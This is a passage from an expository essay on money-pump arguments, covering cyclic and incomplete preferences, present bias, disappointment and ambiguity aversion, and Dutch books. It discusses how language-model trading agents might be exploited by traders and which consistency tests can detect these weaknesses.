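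These examples work, but an uncertain model need not cycle. For example, a model that applies the softmax to fixed scores is uncertain about every answer, and by the Gumbel equivalence its choices match a probability distribution over complete rankings, as Goldstein requires. Yet its most likely answers always follow the order of its scores, so it never cycles at temperature 0. With random draws it does contradict itself, but the swap calculation shows that the cost can be small. Goldstein mentions such models in a footnote and leaves them to later research. Cycles are rare in choices between gambles and portfolios, which suggests that real models are often closer to this case than to the mix of rankings above.

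The assumption of uncertainty is also harder to defend for agents that reason before answering. Once a model has written that A is worth 12, B is worth 10 and swapping B for A costs 1, "accept" is by far the most likely next word, even though Goldstein argues that training discourages extreme probabilities. The uncertainty remains in the step that produced 12 and 10, and a new session may produce other numbers. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, which both reason before answering, still failed the test that Chawla and colleagues ran.

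An agent with tools could avoid leaving its final choice to word probabilities by passing each offer to a short program that keeps one fixed price list and rejects any trade that loses value by that list. Repeating a bad offer would then no longer be enough to get it accepted. However, the model's words would still determine when the program runs and what is entered, so a stranger could try to influence those steps.

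Goldstein's largest concession is about agents that keep records. The examples above put each question to the model separately, but if the model can see its earlier answers, Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents it from making later answers consistent with them. Goldstein compares such a model to a resolute chooser, an agent that sticks to a plan once made. An agent that has paid to swap C for B and then B for A can see this in its log and refuse to pay for C again. A trader can get around this protection by waiting for a fresh session or finding another copy of the model with its own log, because the agent then has no earlier answers to match.

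## How a sequence of trades exploits an agent, and how an agent can avoid it

A trader has to make a series of offers to profit from a cycle in an agent's preferences. The agent may anticipate later offers or remember earlier ones, so whether it loses money depends on how it plans as well as on what it prefers.

### The pump as a decision tree

A decision tree maps the choices an agent may face. Each node is a choice, each branch is an option, and each end point is what the agent finally holds. In the earlier pump, the agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and stops as soon as the agent refuses. To keep the tree simple, philosophers often charge a fee only on the last swap and write A− for A minus that fee. The fee is small enough that the agent still prefers A− to B. The agent also prefers C to A−. It ends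 with A if it refuses the first offer, C if it refuses the second, B if it refuses the third, and A− if it accepts all three.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best, as long as nothing unexpected happens. An agent can fail to do this even if its preferences never change, because some options disappear as it moves through a decision tree. *Money-Pump Arguments* compares several ways of choosing.

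A myopic agent treats every offer as the last one it will ever get. It accepts all three and ends with A−.

A naive agent compares all the end points, picks an acceptable one and plans to reach it, without checking whether it will later abandon the plan. With cyclic preferences, every end point is worse than some other, so the agent needs a rule to decide which are acceptable. One such rule excludes an option if another option beats it and also beats everything it beats. This excludes A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only option that A− beats. A, B and C remain acceptable. If the agent plans to reach B, it accepts two offers and must then choose between B and A−. It prefers A−, so it abandons its plan and pays.

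A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backward from the last one, a method called backward induction. It knows that it would trade B for A− at the last offer, so accepting B would leave it with A−. It prefers C to A−, so it would refuse B and keep C. Accepting C at the start therefore means ending with C, which it prefers to A, so it makes that one swap and stops. If each swap costs 1 unit and the agent starts with A and 10 units, it ends with C and 9 units, which it prefers to what it started with.

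A resolute agent adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when it would otherwise have chosen differently. If it plans to keep A, it refuses every offer.

### Pumps that work against foresight

Backward induction stops the simple pump because one refusal ends the trading. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz, 2014) describes a trader who repeats any offer the agent refuses. There are three rounds, and the agent again reasons backward from the last one.

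- In round 3, it accepts whatever the trader offers, because it always prefers the next item to the one it holds.
- In round 2, it may hold C. Accepting B would then lead to A− in round 3, while refusing would only delay the swap and lead to B. It prefers A−, so it accepts. If it still holds A, accepting C would lead to B and refusing would lead to C. It prefers B, so it accepts here too.
- In round 1, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so it accepts.

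The agent makes all three swaps and pays for what it already had, even though it foresaw everything. Rabinowicz proved that the scheme works for any number of items and laps, as long as the total fees are too small to reverse a preference.

To work out what to do in round 1 under this scheme, the agent must assume that it would choose rationally even after an irrational move. It might doubt this. Suppose it expects that accepting C in round 1 would be a mistake, and that it would then make further mistakes and get stuck with C. Refusing, which leads to B, is then the better choice. But if the agent refuses, it never finds out whether its prediction was right.

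Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by changing the offers. The agent again starts with A, but now it gets the next offer only if it refuses the current one, and trading ends once it accepts. The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up.

| Offer | If it refuses, the agent expects to end with | So it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small fee to keep A | B | Pays, because it prefers A− to B |
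| B for A, free | C | Would accept, because it prefers B to C |
| C for A, free | A | Would accept, because it prefers C to A |

The agent pays the fee immediately, so the trader never has to make the other two offers. This only requires the agent to trust itself to choose rationally at points it can reach by rational choices. Suppose that refusing to pay were rational. The agent would then still trust itself when offered B. If refusing B were also rational, the agent would expect to take C next. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and it would take B. Since it prefers A− to B, refusing to pay can't be rational either.

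The fee can be large. If the agent will always pay one more cent to move up its ranking, the trader can plan a series of possible offers, each costing a cent less than the one before. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's example, the series contains about 100 million offers and opens with a demand for $1,000,000.02. The agent pays this, so the trader never makes the other offers.

The next table shows what each kind of agent can end up with in the three pumps. For the naive agent, it lists every result possible under the rule described above.

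| Agent | Simple pump | Persistent trader | Fee up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | A− | C |
| Naive | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A− | A− |
| Resolute, planning to keep A | A | A | A |

The up-front fee exploits only the sophisticated agent. A myopic agent sees no reason to pay for what it already has, so it refuses the fee, then turns down B and takes C for free. A trader therefore needs to know how the agent plans as well as what it prefers.

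Both pumps that work against agents with foresight also assume that the agent knows and believes the whole schedule of offers. An agent in an open market rarely knows what a stranger will propose next, so it has little information to use for backward induction. The simple pump is probably more dangerous there, even though philosophers regard it as the weakest argument against cyclic preferences.

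### Committing to a plan

Rabinowicz points out that all these schemes work only on agents that decide about each offer separately. An agent that made a single decision about the whole schedule would never choose to end with A−, because refusing every offer would leave it with A. On this view, acyclic preferences protect agents that can't or don't decide about the whole schedule at once. Trading agents are often designed this way, with programs that call the model separately for each decision.

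The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as a realistic way to get much of the same protection. A resolute agent could still depart from its plan at any node, but sticks to it. Rabinowicz reads McClennen as saying that the plan is a reasonable compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves, and that all of them benefit from keeping to it.

Gustafsson replies that this makes the agent choose irrationally. Suppose the agent faces the up-front fee and plans to refuse every offer. When the trader offers C for A at the end, the agent prefers C, all things considered. The plan was attractive because it avoided paying for A, but the agent can no longer lose that fee, so keeping A now only means giving up something better. Gustafsson's general principle is that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach.

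Gustafsson also rejects other versions of resoluteness. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, it has given up its cyclic preferences, which is the change the money-pump argument supports. If it refuses a trade because it hates having been money-pumped, it is letting a past loss affect a choice that can't undo that loss. And if it makes itself unable to deviate from the plan, it has used an option that was not in the original decision tree.

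These objections seem reasonable as an account of rationality, but they matter less to an agent's owner, because an agent that sticks to its plan keeps its money even if sticking to the plan is irrational. Gustafsson is defending an argument about which preferences are rational and doesn't claim that money pumps are effective ways to make money. An owner can even enforce the plan with a program that blocks any trade outside it.

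### Remembering what it gave up

A log of its past holdings can protect an agent that made no plan. Suppose an agent with the same preference cycle starts with A and 10 units, and pays 1 unit per swap. It could refuse any trade that would return it to an item it held before, but with less money. The agent swaps A for C and C for B, then refuses to buy A back. This ends the pumping, but leaves the agent with B and 8 units when it would have preferred to keep A and 10 units.

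A stricter rule is for the agent to refuse any trade that would leave it with something worse than an option it gave up earlier. The agent swaps A for C and then refuses B, because it has already given up A, which it prefers to B. It ends with C and 9 units, like the sophisticated agent, but without predicting anything. It refuses B however many times the persistent trader offers it.

Under the stricter rule, an agent with cyclic preferences refuses to trade C for B, even though it prefers B. It can also run out of permitted options, because once it has turned down A, B and C, each is worse than another that it turned down.

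*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects that Gustafsson's principle treats agents as if they had no past. One answer replies that adding memory avoids the example but doesn't settle whether we should describe a system with cyclic preferences as pursuing outcomes at all. Gustafsson holds that an agent may remember A and still have no reason to care about it once it is gone. But the rule protects the agent's money whether or not the agent has a good reason to follow it.

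A language model's protection depends on the log, and it loses that protection when a fresh session starts. The model also has to recognize A when the trader describes it in other words.

### Agents that cannot rank everything

The memory rule works better for agents whose preferences are incomplete but contain no cycles, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it choose the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

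*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of preferences that no utility function can represent. An agent has no preference between mushroom and anchovy pizza, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If "no preference" meant equal utility, all three would have the same utility, and the agent could not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

An agent with a gap can appear to have a cycle when researchers record its choices separately. It may pick the album over the egg plus a dollar on one occasion and the egg over the album on another, though it prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. A trader could exploit this by giving it the album for the egg plus a dollar, then the egg for the album, and keeping the dollar. Unlike the agent with A, B and C, this agent could refuse either swap without going against any preference.

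Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg plus a dollar therefore keeps the album rather than taking the egg alone. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, it knows the decision tree, and it can use backward induction.

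If the agent can always keep what it holds, it doesn't need to know which offers are coming. Under the rule, its current holding is never worse than anything it has turned down. The rule also never blocks an offer that the agent prefers to its current holding. If such an offer were worse than something the agent had turned down, then by transitivity the current holding would be worse too, which the rule has already prevented.

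The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested an even simpler rule, under which the agent trades only for something strictly better than what it has. This rule needs no memory and also stops the trade with the egg and the album. But it can make the agent miss a gain. If the agent could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

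Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the memory rule is a known form of resolute choice. He argued that the agent has no reason to rule out the egg at the second swap, because the egg is not worse than the album and the egg plus a dollar is no longer available. Thornley answered that the question is how advanced AI agents will behave rather than what rationality requires of them. An agent might follow the rule without having a reason that would satisfy a philosopher, and its behavior is what matters to its owner.

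Another reader asked whether the rule gradually makes the agent's preferences complete. After choosing the album over the egg plus a dollar, the agent acts as if it preferred the album to the egg. Thornley accepted that, after turning down enough options, the agent would behave as if its preferences had no gaps left. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a related rule for choosing among plans and proves that the rule prevents sure losses for naive and sophisticated agents, including in many cases under uncertainty. It also argues that some gaps always remain. A critic of the paper objects that its proposal only moves the narrowing of the agent's choices to the start. Whether gaps remain matters to Thornley because he wants to use incomplete preferences to design agents that allow people to shut them down. It matters less for protecting money, since the agent avoids the loss either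 way.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley also disputes a broader claim that writers on AI safety have repeated for about fifteen years. They say that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) or else risk choosing a strategy that is worse for it than another available one. Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms fit an expected utility function, but it isn't about exploitation. Dutch book theorems constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

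In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a simple theorem about how much an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other. If these payments never add up to a positive total over a round trip, the agent's preferences can't form a cycle, because it would pay to go around one. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much weaker than establishing that the agent maximizes expected utility. The two agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that never follows an inferior strategy must act as if it maximized expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* also objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly.

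The more substantial disagreement is about whether completeness is a reasonable assumption. Oliver Habryka thought it was, and asked for a concrete example of a highly capable system without it. Jan Kulveit replied that thinking takes resources, so no real agent can rank everything. For a trading agent, Kulveit's point seems stronger. An agent that has never compared two obscure tokens may have no settled preference between them, and refusing to trade them can take less effort than forming one.

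### What a trader needs

Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, asked who would run a money pump on an advanced AI, since most pumps look contrived without an adversary. He suggested financial markets as one possible source of pressure. A trading agent faces adversaries there, but they can pump it only if several conditions hold at once.

The trader has to control the sequence of offers. If the agent can get C for A elsewhere for a smaller fee, a trader who charges more loses the business, and competition pushes the fee toward zero. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even when a monopolist could exploit them. An earlier version (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds transaction costs, which make money-losing series of trades plausible, but only for naive agents, who mispredict their own future behavior. An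 owner might therefore reduce the risk by letting the agent compare several counterparties, though this would not help if they all worked for the same adversary.

The trader must also know the agent's preferences well enough to set the fees. Suppose the agent would pay up to 2 units to move from B to A, up to 2 from C to B, but only up to 0.5 from A to C. A trader who knows all three limits can collect almost 4.5 units per lap, while one who charges the same fee for every swap can collect at most 1.5. If the agent starts with A and the trader asks for 1 unit per swap, the agent refuses the first swap, from A to C, and the trader gets nothing. The trader can search for the limits by trial and error, but repeated refusals give the agent time to notice a pattern.

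To collect fees for more than one lap of trades, the trader usually needs repeated access to an agent that doesn't learn. Gustafsson cites research finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. The huge up-front fee avoids this problem because the trader takes everything in one payment. But it works only if the agent looks ahead perfectly and believes that 100 million offers are scheduled, and few agents are likely to do both.

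A cycle in an agent's separate choices is therefore not enough to make it lose money. Planning can stop the simple pump, and a firm commitment or a good log can also stop the more elaborate ones. *On money pumps* (2001) presents a more general result, that an agent whose behavior satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions can still be invulnerable to money pumps and take full advantage of opportunities. A poor budget-task score is a warning, but it doesn't prove that a trader can exploit the agent. Some agents lose money over time without any cycle in their static choices, so a perfect score doesn't prove an agent safe either.

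## Preferences that pass budget tests and still lose money over time

In a budget task, an agent makes all its choices as if at one moment, before any uncertainty resolves, and it never states a probability. It can follow a fixed utility function throughout the task and still lose money to a trader who returns a month later or halfway through a gamble.

### Half value for anything later

Suppose an agent gives money its full value today and half its value on any later date, a pattern economists call present bias. If the agent divides points between money today and money in a month, it maximizes x₁ + ½x₂, where x₁ is today's payment and x₂ is next month's. It takes today's money unless a point buys more than twice as much next month. The agent maximizes this same function at all prices, so its choices satisfy GARP.

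The agent has some cash and a claim to 100 at date 1. At date 0, a trader offers to swap the claim for 150 at date 2, for a fee of 5. At date 1, the trader offers to reverse the swap for another 5.

| Date | Value of 100 at date 1 | Value of 150 at date 2 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 | Pays 5 to swap 100 for 150 |
| 1 | 100 | 75 | Pays 5 to swap back |

The agent ends with 90 when it could have kept 100. It would have accepted fees of almost 25 each time, which would have left it with just over 50. Its preferences contain no cycle on either date.

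A myopic or naive agent loses money this way. A sophisticated agent declines the first swap because it foresees that it would later pay to undo it, but a trader can still take money from this agent. Suppose the agent already owns the claim to 150 at date 2, and the trader plans to offer 100 for it at date 1. At date 0, the trader asks for 5 to cancel that offer. The agent knows that it would accept the offer at date 1. At date 0, however, it values the 100 at only 50 and the claim at 75, so it pays the 5. It could have kept the claim for free by refusing the offer at date 1.

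### Why one date is not enough

Chen and colleagues' time task always compared money today with money in a month. An agent that halves the value of money for every month of delay would make the same choices in that task as the present-biased agent. But if the dates in the example are one month apart, this agent values the 150 at only 37.5 at date 0, so it refuses the first swap, and its preference never reverses.

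Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse.

- Stationarity: on any given date, delaying two payments equally does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Time invariance: the agent treats "today or next week" the same way whatever today's date is.
- Time consistency: the agent's ranking of two payments on fixed calendar dates stays the same as those dates approach.

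Any two of these properties imply the third. The present-biased agent is time invariant but not stationary, so it cannot be time consistent. A tester could detect this inconsistency at date 0 by also asking about one month versus two, but only by assuming time invariance. Another agent might value all dates equally at date 0 and then, short of cash at date 1, halve the value of anything later. It would answer every question at date 0 with perfect patience, yet make the same two swaps and lose the same 10.

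Halevy tested how often this happens among first-year economics students. They chose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, then faced the same choice with payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, when the earlier of those two payments had become immediate, they chose between them again. Halevy's main analysis covers 117 students.

| Answers in week 0 | Same choice in week 4 | Different choice in week 4 |
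|---|---|---|
| Same for both pairs of dates | 41 | 25 |
| Different for the two pairs | 15 | 36 |

In week 0, 66 students would have passed a test, but 25 of them, or 38 percent, later changed their choice. Ignoring differences of $1 lowers the share to 30 percent. Students who would have failed the test changed their choices more often, so it had some value. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash on one of the dates, which can also happen to a trading agent.

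With a language model, an experimenter can change the date in the prompt instead of waiting a month, and GARP can detect present bias if the experimenter pools choices from both dates. Suppose that at date 0 a point buys 1.1 units of money at date 1 or 1.2 at date 2. The present-biased agent spends its 100 points on 120 units at date 2. At date 1, a point buys 1 unit immediately or 1.8 at date 2, and the agent takes 100 units immediately. Each choice is the one the agent most prefers on that date, but together they give an efficiency score of 0.91 and a money pump index of 21 percent.

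### Language models and waiting

Researchers usually measure patience with direct choices between a sooner and a later payment. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) models the value of a payment as its size multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. The present-biased agent's weight would be 1 for no delay and ½ for any delay. These weights describe choices made on one date, and predicting later choices from them requires assuming time invariance, meaning that the same weights apply on every date.

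Chen and colleagues estimated nearly equal weights on today's money and later money for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which implies almost no impatience. The weight on today's money was 0.504, compared with 0.67 for an agent that values later money half as much.

A model's own explanation is poor evidence of present bias. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but preferred the 20 cents once the earlier payment fell to 16 cents. The model's quoted explanation mentions hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that is strongest for short delays. But an agent with a constant discount rate could make the same choices. To tell the two kinds of discounting apart, a researcher would have to offer the same amounts with both payments moved earlier or later.

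Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found odd results in two small Alibaba models that reason before answering. Qwen3-4B required less extra money for longer waits. A model with this pattern could prefer $105 in a year to $100 now, and $100 now to $105 in a month. If it also preferred getting the $105 sooner, its preferences would form an ordinary cycle. The larger Qwen3-8B did require more for longer waits, though it discounted short delays only weakly. Tak and colleagues' statistical model uses the time between the payments and the size of the premium, but not how soon the earlier payment arrives, so it cannot identify present bias. This evidence doesn't show whether language models reverse such choices as a payment approaches.

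### A gamble behind a gate

An agent's attitude to risk can also lead it to reverse a choice, even if its feelings about time never change. In Faruk Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, outcomes worse than what a gamble is worth to the agent count extra. With a parameter of 0.5, they count one and a half times as much. If utility is linear in money, a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing has the value

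px / (p + 1.5(1 − p)).

| Gamble | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,909 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 545 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 571 |

The agent prefers the sure 3,000 to the 80 percent chance of 4,000. But when both chances are divided by four, it prefers the 20 percent chance of 4,000 to the 25 percent chance of 3,000. This violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Roughly, the axiom is that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles should not change which one an agent prefers.

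A budget task with two equally likely assets does not reveal the problem. Under the formula, the agent maximizes 0.4 times the larger payoff plus 0.6 times the smaller. It buys equal amounts of both assets unless one costs more than 1.5 times as much as the other, in which case it buys only the cheaper one. These choices satisfy GARP. Chen and colleagues' fitted utility function allows a weight of 0.4 on the larger payoff, but their pooled estimates were 0.508 for GPT and 0.618 for people, so neither showed disappointment aversion overall.

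A trader can profit from this agent by putting the choice behind a gate that opens with 25 percent probability. The agent starts with a ticket that pays 3,000 if the gate opens. The trader offers another ticket, with an 80 percent chance of paying 4,000 if the gate opens, or 20 percent overall.

| Moment | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 3,000 if it opens (worth 545) | 80% chance of 4,000 if it opens (worth 571) | 26 |
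| After the gate opens | 80% chance of 4,000 (worth 2,909) | 3,000 for sure | 91 |

Suppose the trader charges 20 before the gate and 80 after it. If the gate opens, the agent has its original 3,000 but has paid 100. If the gate stays shut, the agent has nothing and has paid 20. Either way, it would have been better off keeping its first ticket.

A sophisticated agent foresees the second swap and refuses the first. *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how to make this agent pay as well. In this version, the agent starts with the ticket for a chance at 4,000, and if the gate opens, the trader will offer to swap it for a sure 3,000 for free. The agent knows that it would accept. Before the gate, however, the swap would replace a ticket worth 571 to the agent with one worth 545, so it pays up to 26 to cancel the offer. It could have kept its ticket for free by declining the offer later.

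Tak and colleagues tested language models on Independence and three other axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity and continuity. Across model families, versions that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. The headline score combines all four axioms, so it does not show how often the gate would work against the models.

More detailed tests of Qwen3-4B are reassuring about this pump, because with reasoning on, the model chose almost exactly by expected value. Such an agent takes the chance of 4,000 both before and after the gate opens, because 80 percent of 4,000 is 3,200, so the trader earns nothing from the second swap. But when Tak and colleagues told the model to act as a mildly fearful person, it never gambled. If a trader could make the agent act this way after the gate opened, it might pay for the gamble while calm and pay again to get out of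 it while "afraid". The researchers did not test this sequence.

### Paying to avoid information

People often prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion. For example, an ambiguity-averse agent might value a ticket at 50 if it pays 100 when a fair coin lands heads, and value a ticket on tails the same. If a ball is drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, the agent might value a ticket that pays 100 on red at only 40, and value a ticket on black the same.

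One explanation is that the agent thinks anywhere from 40 to 60 percent of the balls may be red, and judges each purchase by the worst case in that range. When it divides a budget between red and black tickets, it therefore maximizes 0.4 times the larger payoff plus 0.6 times the smaller. It makes the same purchases as the disappointment-averse agent, so it also has an efficiency score of 1.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026) prove in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that such agents are vulnerable to money pumps. The example below adds numbers to their argument. Someone flips the coin and draws a ball without showing the agent either result. An assistant then announces whether the two match, counting heads with red or tails with black as a match.

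After "match", the heads and red tickets win together, so the agent has no reason to prefer heads. After "no match", red wins only if the coin landed tails, so an agent that treats heads and tails alike is indifferent between the two tickets. The agent valued the heads ticket at 10 more than the red one before the announcement, but that difference disappears after either announcement.

A naive agent that holds a red ticket will pay 5 units of money to swap it for a heads ticket. After the announcement, the trader offers the red ticket back along with 1 unit, and the agent accepts. It now has its original ticket but is 4 units poorer. A sophisticated agent that starts with a heads ticket can foresee that it would accept the trader's offer and end up with a red ticket and 1 unit, together worth 41 units to it now. It therefore pays 5 units to stop the announcement and the offer, although it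 could have kept its ticket for free.

The proof works even if the agent does not treat heads and tails alike. Suppose that after "no match" the agent still prefers the heads ticket to the red one. Red now wins only on tails, so the agent prefers heads to tails. Black now wins only on heads, so the agent must also prefer black to tails, which reverses its original preference. A trader can use that reversal instead.

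Elga and Gustafsson assume that, after learning something, the agent compares tickets only by what they pay in the cases still possible. They also assume complete and transitive preferences, but no particular theory of ambiguity. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein had earlier suggested that sophisticated choice would let ambiguity-averse agents avoid such losses.

A simpler trade works if the agent keeps judging by the worst case and updates on the announcement. The announcement makes the odds of heads unknown. The chance could be as low as 40 percent after "match" if 40 percent of the balls are red, or after "no match" if 60 percent are. The agent therefore lowers its value for the heads ticket from 50 to 40 whichever announcement it hears. A trader can sell the agent the ticket for 49 before the announcement and buy it back for 41 afterward.

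Tak and colleagues found strong ambiguity aversion in Qwen3-4B, which usually chose a known 50-50 gamble over one with an unknown mix. This makes the model a more plausible target for the announcement than for the gate. However, in a single choice, a model could also prefer the known odds because it believes the unknown mix is unfavorable. Elga and Gustafsson's argument applies only if the model prefers the known odds both when it bets on an event and when it bets against it.

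### Selling for less than it would pay

Tak and colleagues also asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an object and the highest price they would pay for it. People usually ask for more than they would pay. This tendency, called the endowment effect, makes them miss some trades but protects them from being pumped. Qwen3-4B was instead willing to pay more for an object than it would sell it for, and the researchers saw similar trends in other reasoning models.

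A trader can exploit this gap repeatedly, as in the earlier token example, but without changing how the object is described. The loss requires no delay or unresolved gamble. A budget task cannot detect it because the agent only buys. The models only stated prices for hypothetical objects, so an agent making repeated trades might still notice the pattern and stop. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to propose fair prices instead of protecting their own interests.

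### Probabilities that do not add up

Budget choices also don't test an agent's stated probabilities. The agent in the earlier Dutch book gave an event and its opposite a 51 percent chance each. When it divides points between an asset that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it doesn't, it can choose exactly as an agent that gives each a 50 percent chance would, because only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the choice.

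In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured such errors in 15 models, using 100 stock-date pairs. For each pair, they gave the model 60 days of returns and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. Any combination of ranges is an event, which gives 14 events after excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Each model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers.

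The researchers then computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee at those probabilities. In one case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the return falling in each of two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 to it falling in either one. A bettor can buy bets on the two separate ranges and sell a bet on the combined range. With a third of a unit on each bet, the profit is 0.0111, whatever the stock does.

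The most coherent model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit against it of 0.2 percent of the total stake. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed almost 20 percent. On bets with a total stake of $10,000, the first would lose about $21 and the second about $2,000. The sample also included Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. More coherent models usually forecast more accurately, but the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

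Sampling noise explains little of the problem for GPT-OSS-120B. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, and averaging its answers helped only modestly. How the researchers asked mattered more. When they asked about all 14 events together, the guaranteed profit nearly vanished. Irrelevant notes from the person requesting the forecast could increase that profit about tenfold. Some of the largest effects came from notes that mentioned a gut feeling that the chance was "around 70%" or expressed optimism about the stock. A remark about having had coffee that morning also made a statistically significant difference.

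An agent that meets strangers one at a time is closer to the version with separate sessions. Its losses could still differ from these figures, because the models stated probabilities but never agreed to bet at them. Andrews cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions.

In *Consistency checks for language model forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) had already linked forecasts by rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. According to Andrews, they found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and they found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is more complete for a given set of events because it searches all combinations of bets, not just those that break selected rules.

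### A stronger test at one date

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito devised a static test of beliefs and risk preferences together in 2015. It uses the same kind of purchases as Chen and colleagues' risk task, where each asset pays in one possible state of the world. But it tests whether the purchases fit subjective expected utility, with one set of probabilities for the states and one concave utility function for money.

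Their condition, which Andrews gives in full, uses pairs of payoffs, from any rounds, in which one payoff is larger than the other. If each state and each round appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, the product of the larger payoffs' prices must not exceed the product of the smaller payoffs' prices. Balancing the states cancels out the agent's beliefs, and balancing the rounds cancels out differences in what a unit of budget is worth to it. The condition then requires an agent with a concave utility function to buy its larger payoffs, on the whole, where they are cheaper.

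The following four rounds show that this test can detect the disappointment-averse agent.

| Round | Prices of the two assets | Budget | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1.4 | 24 | 10 and 10 |
| 2 | 1.4 and 1 | 48 | 20 and 20 |
| 3 | 1 and 1.6 | 48 | 48 and 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 and 1 | 48 | 0 and 48 |

The choices satisfy GARP, but an agent that maximizes expected utility and thinks the two states equally likely could not make them. In round 1, the agent declines to give up a unit of the second asset for 1.4 of the first, so a unit of money above 10 must be worth at most 71 percent of one below 10. Round 2 implies a similar drop at 20, so a unit above 20 must be worth at most 51 percent of one below 10. In round 3, however, the agent holds 48 in one state and nothing in the other, and it declines to give up 1.6 units of the first asset for one of the second. Money near 48 must then be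 worth at least 62.5 percent as much as the first unit, which contradicts the 51 percent limit.

Assuming different beliefs would not make the explanation work. If the agent thought the first state more likely, round 3 would be easier to explain, but round 4 would be harder by the same factor. Six pairs of payoffs from these rounds violate the formal condition, with products of 3.84 for the larger payoffs and 2.56 for the smaller.

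Andrews also proposes a score for this test, which works like the efficiency score but ignores pairs whose payoffs are too close together. The agent scores 0.5 on these four rounds, while its efficiency score is 1. The ambiguity-averse agent would get the same result if the assets were red and black tickets, because it makes the same purchases. Some people consider ambiguity aversion sensible for a system facing real uncertainty, and Andrews points to weaker tests that permit it.

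As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this kind of test to a language model's choices. The test would be a useful addition for an owner because it can use the same kind of budget data and rules out two of the sources of loss described above. But the present-biased agent can still pass, because every payoff in the test arrives on the same date. An agent can also pass if it buys assets based on one coherent set of probabilities but states a different set when a stranger asks for a forecast.

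The test also does not check how beliefs change. Suppose an agent gives rain a 50 percent chance but lowers that to 40 percent after any weather bulletin, good or bad. It could pass Echenique and Saito's test both before and after the bulletin. Yet a trader can charge it 49 for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, then buy the ticket back for 41 after the bulletin, making 8 whatever the weather. To avoid this, the agent's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after the news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. Andrews cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found violations of a related condition in language models' predictions.

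## Whether preferences carry over from money allocation to other tasks

Besides dividing budgets, a trading agent answers messages, decides how long to look for a better price and advises its owner. Its choices on a budget task can predict how it handles these other tasks only if the same preferences guide both.

### Equally consistent, with different preferences

Suppose a model completes one budget task with risky assets and another with uncertain deliveries of groceries. Its choices could satisfy GARP within each task, or get the same consistency score of 0.99 in both, without being guided by the same preferences. For example, the model might avoid risk with assets and seek it with groceries.

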